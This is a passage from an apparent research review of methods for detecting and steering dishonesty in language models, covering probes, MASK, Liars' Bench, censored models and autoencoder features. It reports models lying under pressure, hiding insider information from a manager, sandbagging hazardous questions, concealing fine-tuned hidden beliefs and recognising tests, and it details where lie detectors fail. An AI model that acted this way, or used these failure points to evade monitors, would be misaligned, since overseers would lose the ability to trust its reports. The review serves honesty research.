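| Gemma | Statement alone | 84 | 47 | 18 |
| Gemma | Reply to a question | 80 | 64 | 5 |

When given the statements without the questions, the probes missed around half of the misleading answers. A perfect probe for default belief would miss all of them, because a true but misleading statement doesn't contradict anything the model believes. The probes flagged the rest for some other reason, perhaps because the statements were unusual. They can't have detected an attempt to mislead, since a sentence about LEDs is misleading only as an answer to a question about Broadcom's industry.

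Including the question raised the detection rate for misleading answers and reduced false alarms. Berger suggests that these probes may detect deceptiveness as well as falsity. But the misleading answers are also indirect, so the probes may respond to indirectness instead. We could test this by adding harmless answers that are equally indirect, such as a reply about LEDs that also says Broadcom now makes semiconductors.

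Berger also proposes looking for representations of what the listener believes. A detector could then flag statements that the model expects to create a false belief, even if the statements are true. This would differ from detecting statements that contradict the model's own beliefs, so we shouldn't expect the two directions to match.

### One trait with facets, or several traits

The best way to tell whether different kinds of direct lies share a component is to train probes without one kind and test them on it. Al Zami and colleagues did this with six datasets for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on a single dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the other five. Probes trained on five datasets together averaged 0.850 on the sixth. We would expect this improvement if the lies share a component, though some of it may come from having more training data.

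The shared component may not be specific to lying. Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction from sycophantic roles, such as a flatterer, and blunt ones, such as a critic, none of which was deceptive. This direction averaged 0.936 on the lies outside the denied-knowledge dataset, where wording matters most, slightly better than any direction built from deceptive roles. It may have detected a general willingness to say what someone wants to hear, which would also be common in datasets where a prompt pushes the model to lie.

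In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found less evidence of a shared component. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using half of the lie types in their data. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, and more varied training data didn't help. Transfer depended on surface similarity. For example, training on denials of one ability helped with deliberately bad chess moves, while training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

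These detectors are whole fine-tuned models rather than directions, so they may fail for different reasons than directions do. Some of the labels are also doubtful, since a stronger model that reviewed them changed about a quarter. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a company's spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in character. If so, a detector that treats an answer given in character as honest would be right, and the low score would come from the label.

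Different kinds of direct lies most plausibly share a component, which any single dataset mixes with features of its own. A shared component explains the moderate cosine similarities between the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception, and the gains from pooled training, better than entirely separate traits would. There is much weaker evidence for a single general direction that would work on every new kind of lie. Sycophancy might be weakly related to direct lying or, in some cases, might be a sincere change of mind. Misleading truths need a separate measure.

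A comparison of methods should therefore treat each kind of dishonesty as a separate trait. If a researcher applies every method to instructed, spontaneous and sycophantic lies, the matrix can show how much agreement drops when the kind of lie changes and how much it drops when the method changes. For example, if directions from two methods correlate at 0.49 when both come from the same kind of lie but at 0.25 when they come from different kinds, the change in the kind of lie explains the drop.

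## Whether the directions predict and change honest behaviour

Two honesty directions can agree closely even if neither has anything to do with lying. To test for a connection to lying, we need a criterion, meaning honest and dishonest behaviour that researchers identify without using the directions. We can then check whether a direction predicts this behaviour and whether steering along the direction changes it.

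### What a sound criterion needs

A lie contradicts the model's default belief, so researchers have to establish that belief separately from the statement they label. If they used a probe to choose the labels, the probe's success in predicting them would mean little.

MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, meets these conditions fairly well. Its labels come from comparing the model's statement under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, as interpreted by a judge model, so they don't depend on activations. People wrote the pressure prompts for its 1,500 examples and avoided phrases such as "new evidence suggests", which might change the model's belief instead of pressuring it to lie.

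The label applies to a single response, because the same prompt doesn't always produce a lie. GPT-4o lied on 44.5 percent of the examples when it answered each one once, and lied at least once on 63.0 percent when it answered each one ten times. A direction applied only to the prompt can therefore predict how likely a lie is, but not whether a particular response contains one.

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand to check the judge, and its labels matched theirs in 86.4 percent of cases. Labelling errors limit a detector's measured performance. If 13.6 percent of the labels were wrong at random in two classes of equal size, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.86.

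They also asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been true, using a prompt meant to take it out of its role. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6 percent of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. This is a useful baseline for honesty directions, because a direction that detects lies less well than a follow-up question adds little in practice.

### Detecting deception in Llama 3.3 70B

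In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied their pretend-to-be-honest probe to responses that Llama 3.3 70B had written itself:

| Test | What the model does when it deceives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Lies as a character who would gain from it | 0.964 |
| Trading report | Leaves insider information out of a report to its manager | 0.999 |
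| Follow-up on the trade | Denies the insider information when the manager asks | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | Follows an instruction to answer hazardous questions wrongly | 0.983 |

GPT-4o labelled the responses in the first three tests, and the researchers excluded those it labelled ambiguous. This may inflate the probe's scores, since ambiguous cases are probably the hardest to classify. The test with the highest AUROC involves deception by omission, which wouldn't be lying under MASK's definition.

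The researchers also set an alarm threshold that 1 percent of the responses to ordinary requests exceeded. At this threshold, the probe flagged 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses. Most alarms could still be false if deception is rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 responses would produce at most 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

The 1 percent rate also applies only to conversations unrelated to deception. Honest responses in the deception tests often exceeded the threshold. In one role-play, an employee admitted exaggerating his part in a project, and the probe scored this confession above nearly all the responses from ordinary conversations. The researchers suspect that the probe partly detects whether a scene involves deception, which would help it distinguish lies from ordinary chat but not from honest answers in the same scene.

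The threshold is also unreliable. When the researchers read the activations two layers later, the probe caught almost none of the deceptive trading responses, although it still ranked deceptive responses above honest ones reasonably well. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) later found in *Did you lie?* that the released code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive role-play responses that the probe caught from 96 to 73.2 percent. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

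The original study compared the probe with GPT-4o reading whole transcripts, not with Llama's own answer to a follow-up question. GPT-4o detected deception about as well as the probe. This comparison may favour GPT-4o because it had also produced most of the labels, though with more detailed instructions for each test. The deception was usually obvious from the transcript, so these tests don't show that the probe can detect lies a careful reader would miss.

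A probe trained on the values of sparse autoencoder features for the same instruction pairs transferred poorly to the four tests. Training it on the role-play data helped, but it still did worse overall than a probe on ordinary activations.

### Models whose hidden beliefs researchers checked

Probes have done much worse on broader tests. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) includes models that lie because of a prompt and models that lie because of fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues report that both activation probes and a detector that uses follow-up questions performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

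Such failures are hard to interpret if the models aren't lying. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have only learned to repeat the sentence. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs that their supposed lies contradicted.

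They therefore trained 13 models of their own from two versions of Qwen. One kind treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. For example, a model that believed the user was a woman used feminine forms for the speaker when it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. On such tasks, the models trained to hide a user's gender acted on the hidden belief 60 percent of the time with one version of Qwen and 78 percent with the other.

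Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that don't read the written reasoning. One was the pretend-to-be-honest probe. The second asks the model "did you lie?" and applies a probe to the activation where it answers yes or no. The third asks 50 unrelated questions and classifies the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest responses it passes, so 0.5 is chance. These are the medians:

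| Detector | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy | Trained lies: balanced accuracy | Prompted lies: AUROC | Trained lies: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretend-to-be-honest probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The pretend-to-be-honest probe has an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, well above chance, although its balanced accuracy is close to chance. Its threshold came from ordinary chat and didn't suit these conversations. A badly placed threshold can bring balanced accuracy close to 0.5 by flagging almost nothing or almost everything. A detector that flags 5 of 100 lies and 1 of 100 honest answers has a balanced accuracy of (0.05 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.52, and so does one that flags 99 of the lies and 95 of the honest answers. With normally distributed scores and the best threshold, an AUROC of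 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The two probes did equally well on trained lies by AUROC, so the advantage of the "did you lie?" probe may come mostly from a threshold that transfers better.

Fine-tuning isn't the only reason for the decline. When a prompt, rather than fine-tuning, made the original models hide the user's gender, the pretend-to-be-honest probe was again close to chance. The "did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably did cause that probe's decline.

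Asking these models directly can't work, because they were trained to deny the hidden behaviour. A judge model that read their written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had used that reasoning to select the responses, which gave the judge an advantage it wouldn't have with a model that also hides its lies in its reasoning.

Self-reports can also be wrong when a model has nothing to hide. Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions about its aims, including one about whether it had a hidden objective. A follow-up question is a better baseline when the model can describe its own behaviour, which the most widely studied model in this field may not be able to do.

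Lies may be easier to detect in more capable models, at least when the models are prompted to lie. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, every detector did better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. Nobody has shown that this holds for lies that come from training.

### Models trained to censor facts

Researchers can study a model that a company has already trained to withhold facts, instead of building a dishonest one themselves. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used two Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they contain the correct information.

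The test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts, which came from an uncensored model and were checked by a second model. The researchers labelled a response truthful if it was broadly accurate, gave more than half of the relevant facts and contradicted none. They labelled it untruthful if it was inaccurate overall and gave half of the facts or fewer. They dropped mixed cases. These labels don't rely on probes, but they measure accuracy and completeness rather than whether a response contradicts a belief elicited from the model, so a response could count as untruthful partly because it left facts out.

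In the simplest detector, which worked best, the researchers showed the censored model its own response as if another model had written it and asked whether it was factually correct. This was nearly as accurate as asking an uncensored model. The probes, which the researchers built from instructions to give accurate or inaccurate information, were less accurate than this for the 32-billion-parameter model and about as accurate for the 8-billion-parameter one. The probes also had some advantage, because the researchers tried ten pairs of instructions and every layer, and chose among them partly using a few censored responses.

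How the researchers asked also mattered. Asking the model directly whether it had said anything inaccurate worked for the larger model, though with more false alarms. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones. The smaller model could recognize a false statement but didn't reliably admit to having made one, so a poor result on this question doesn't show that a model can't tell its statement was false.

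These results support the view that a direction from contrasting prompts can detect falsehoods that nobody instructed the model to tell. They also show that the direction isn't necessarily better than a well-phrased question. The probe's practical advantage was that it took less compute, because it needs no further text from the model.

### Models trained on wrong answers

One possible way to create dishonesty is to fine-tune a model to give wrong answers. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes separated the two copies' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in every model. Without the fine-tuning, the best probes scored between 0.72 and 0.84.

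Training rewarded wrong answers directly, so the second copy may have just learned to produce them, and the result doesn't show that it still knew the truth and suppressed it. Zolfaghari calls this behaviour synthetic dishonesty and makes no claim about what the copies believe. To test for suppressed knowledge, a researcher would need evidence that the copy still relied on the correct fact somewhere. The French translations provided such evidence for the hidden belief about gender.

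The probe could also have been detecting differences between the copies rather than honesty. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes distinguished these with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. The direction that separated the control copies was nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction, with average cosines below 0.05, but removing it still raised the honesty probes' error measure by 4 to 23 percent. The honesty signal and the signal separating the control copies therefore seem mostly, but not entirely, separate.

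Probes trained on one set of questions transferred well to school and university subjects in four of the five models, with AUROCs above 0.99. But the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on 106 questions that Zolfaghari reworded from the original set, whether by changing single words, changing sentence structure, or translating into another language and back. A direction for dishonesty shouldn't depend this much on phrasing, so the transfer results are weaker evidence of a general direction than they first appear.

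The steering test was inconclusive. Zolfaghari added the direction to the copies trained on correct answers and counted wrong answers to 60 questions at each steering strength. The changes were small and didn't rise steadily with strength. At higher strengths, the outputs Zolfaghari inspected often consisted of repeated words, and comparing such text with reference answers can't measure honesty.

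### Steering on MASK

MASK allows a better test of steering because it separates honesty from knowledge. Ren and colleagues trained small weight changes that moved the activations of two Llama 2 models towards those under an honest instruction. They compared this with simply adding an instruction to be honest and truthful:

| Model | Gain from weight changes | Gain from an instruction |
|---|---|---|
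| Llama 2 7B | 6.6 points | 12.2 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 13.1 points | 8.8 points |

Neither method was consistently better. The score here is 100 minus the percentage of lies.

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, got larger gains without changing any weights. They took the principal component of the differences between honest and dishonest prompts at each layer and added these directions at many layers at once. The strength at layer ℓ was

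α = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / (2σ²))

where μ is the layer with the strongest steering and σ sets how far the steering spreads. With μ = 16 and σ = 4, for instance, layer 16 gets a strength of 1, layer 20 gets 0.61 and layer 24 gets 0.14.

The honesty score rose above both no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 20.8 to 38.0. The results for three other models show how unreliable steering at one layer can be:

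| Model | No steering | One layer | Many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers also tested three other ways of spreading the same total steering strength over the layers: at random, equally over all layers, and equally over a band of neighbouring layers. Their own schedule beat all three, which shows that it matters where the steering is applied. But every version used the honesty directions. To show that the choice of directions matters too, we would need to test the same schedule with random directions, or with directions for another trait such as politeness.

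The score seems to be the share of honest answers, not 100 minus the share of lies. The unsteered 20.8 for Llama 3.1 8B is close to the 18.8 percent of explicitly honest answers that Ren and colleagues reported for this model, and both Qwen models also start near their reported shares. Ren and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B lied in only 23.5 percent of cases, and in most of the rest it was evasive or had no consistent belief. A rise of 17 points could therefore come from fewer lies, fewer evasions or both. Directness is a plausible confound, because a direction that makes a model give clear answers would raise this score even without changing its tendency to lie.

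Góral and colleagues chose their settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported results for the whole benchmark, so the test set included examples used for tuning. They also relied on a single judge model. Even so, tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 17 points, and the gain is good evidence that the directions can affect how a model answers under pressure.

Experiments on the censored models give another reason to doubt that a direction represents honesty just because steering with it makes answers more honest. Casademunt and colleagues tested steering with two honesty directions, but other methods improved honesty more reliably, such as first showing the model 16 questions with truthful answers. Examples of ordinary chat unrelated to truthfulness also helped, so apparently earlier conversation in the prompt weakened the censorship whatever it contained. Steering with an honesty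 direction might likewise disrupt a trained behaviour without making the model more honest in general.

### Features labelled as deception

An autoencoder feature labelled "deception" should be active when a model lies, and suppressing it should make lying less likely. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested both predictions in a game based on *Secret Hitler*. The model secretly leads one team, the other players ask which team it belongs to, and an honest answer would probably make it lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

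Researchers found that in a small Gemma model, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the model's lies. Only a feature labelled as secrecy in interactions was reliably active. They also adjusted more than 100 features related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying about its team whether they turned the features up or as far down as possible. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so adjusting features could affect its output.

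This is evidence against relying on a feature's label, but not against autoencoders in general. The features may respond to text about deception, or the lie may depend on many features that no single adjustment can suppress. The trials were also small, with 2 to 30 games per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary. Lying in a game is also more like following the rules than like deceiving a real user.

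A separate test used unlabelled features to compare responses that carried out an insider trade with refusals to trade. The two groups had clearly different features, but the most distinctive ones concerned financial transactions, securities regulation and the format of trading data, so they probably reflect what the model was writing about. The test also did not compare lying with telling the truth.

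### What a probe reads and what the model uses

A probe can read information that has no effect on the model's answer. Suppose a truth probe adds up two features of an activation, A and B, each with a value of 2. If later layers use only A, removing B lowers the probe's score from 4 to 2 but leaves the answer unchanged. Removing A lowers the score by the same amount but may change the answer.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 9B judge factual statements "True" or "False" after an instruction to deceive. They ranked 16,384 autoencoder features by how closely each one's decoder direction matched a truth probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features that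 best match the probe are not among those that most affect the answer.

The researchers then subtracted sets of features from the activations and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 percent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. The probe's score, however, moved more when the researchers removed probe-only features (24 percent) than when they removed shared ones (5 percent).

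The researchers had picked the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so it isn't surprising that these features had more effect. The gap was smaller in a stricter test, where the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. In that test, removing shared features changed 12.2 percent of the answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5 percent. The low overlap between the lists is therefore more informative than the size of the gap.

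An intervention that made a deceptive model honest should change "True" to "False" for false statements and "False" to "True" for true ones. When a model was instructed to deceive, removing 16 shared features changed its answers on 800 statements from "True" to "False" in 86 cases and from "False" to "True" in only 4. Its accuracy, which was 40 percent before the removal, didn't improve. The features seem to favour the answer "True", whether or not it is honest.

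Tiwari and colleagues first ranked probe features without considering how active each one was, so a feature could rank high even if it was nearly always zero. Removing the top 16 features in this ranking changed 6.1 percent of the answers. When they took activity into account, removing the top 16 changed 17.6 percent. A probe's weights can therefore help find features that the model uses, but only an intervention can confirm that it uses them.

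### When the criterion is wrong

A direction can fail these tests because the labels are wrong. Role-play is the most common reason to doubt the labels. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a short scene, describing the agent's posture and voice, in which the agent assures the President that everything is secure. MASK would label this as a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, because it seems to have interpreted the prompt as a request for fiction.

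A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept identifying as Qwen under normal questioning. They think it had probably accepted the claim. If so, "I am Qwen" would be false but sincere, and a probe would be right to score it as honest. After MASK prompts, by contrast, the model nearly always identified itself correctly once it was told that it could stop role-playing. A follow-up like this could help researchers distinguish an adopted belief from role-play.

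Sometimes a wrong answer isn't meant to mislead. In an early version of a Liars' Bench test, the user says that a correct answer would help to build a biological weapon and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter and then explained that this was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter was probably a substitute for refusing, which the prompt didn't allow. If answers were labelled only by whether the letter was correct, this one would count as deception.

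Errors in the answer key can also make the honesty labels wrong. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the Llama 3.3 70B responses in a later version of this test. It disagreed with the recorded correct answer for 13 percent of the responses labelled honest and 34 percent of those labelled lies. If the honesty label were wrong in every such case, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77. The checking model makes mistakes too, so the true limit is probably higher, but the detector isn't the only reason for an AUROC below 1 on these data.

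Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect various prompts in real use. All except Gemma found most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real users, and larger and newer models were generally more sceptical. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Asking about realism may itself raise suspicion, so these answers don't show that the models considered whether the original prompts were realistic while answering them.

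A model that recognises a test might behave more honestly because it expects someone to check, or lie freely because it thinks no real person will be misled. If it lies mainly in scenarios that look artificial, a direction for "this is a test" will predict lying in the benchmark but not in real use. Researchers could check for this by having the model rate each prompt's realism in a separate conversation and calculating the direction's AUROC separately for realistic and unrealistic prompts.

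Smith and colleagues suggest a more demanding check, which tests whether behaviour depends on what someone else believes. A dog that whines at the door to be let out may have learned only that whining works, but if it stops when its owner is clearly sceptical, it is more likely to be responding to what the owner believes. Researchers could similarly vary what the manager in the insider-trading test already knows. If a model denies having had the tip only when the manager has no proof, it is probably trying to influence what the manager believes. Such denials are better test cases for an honesty direction than denials the model repeats whatever the manager knows.
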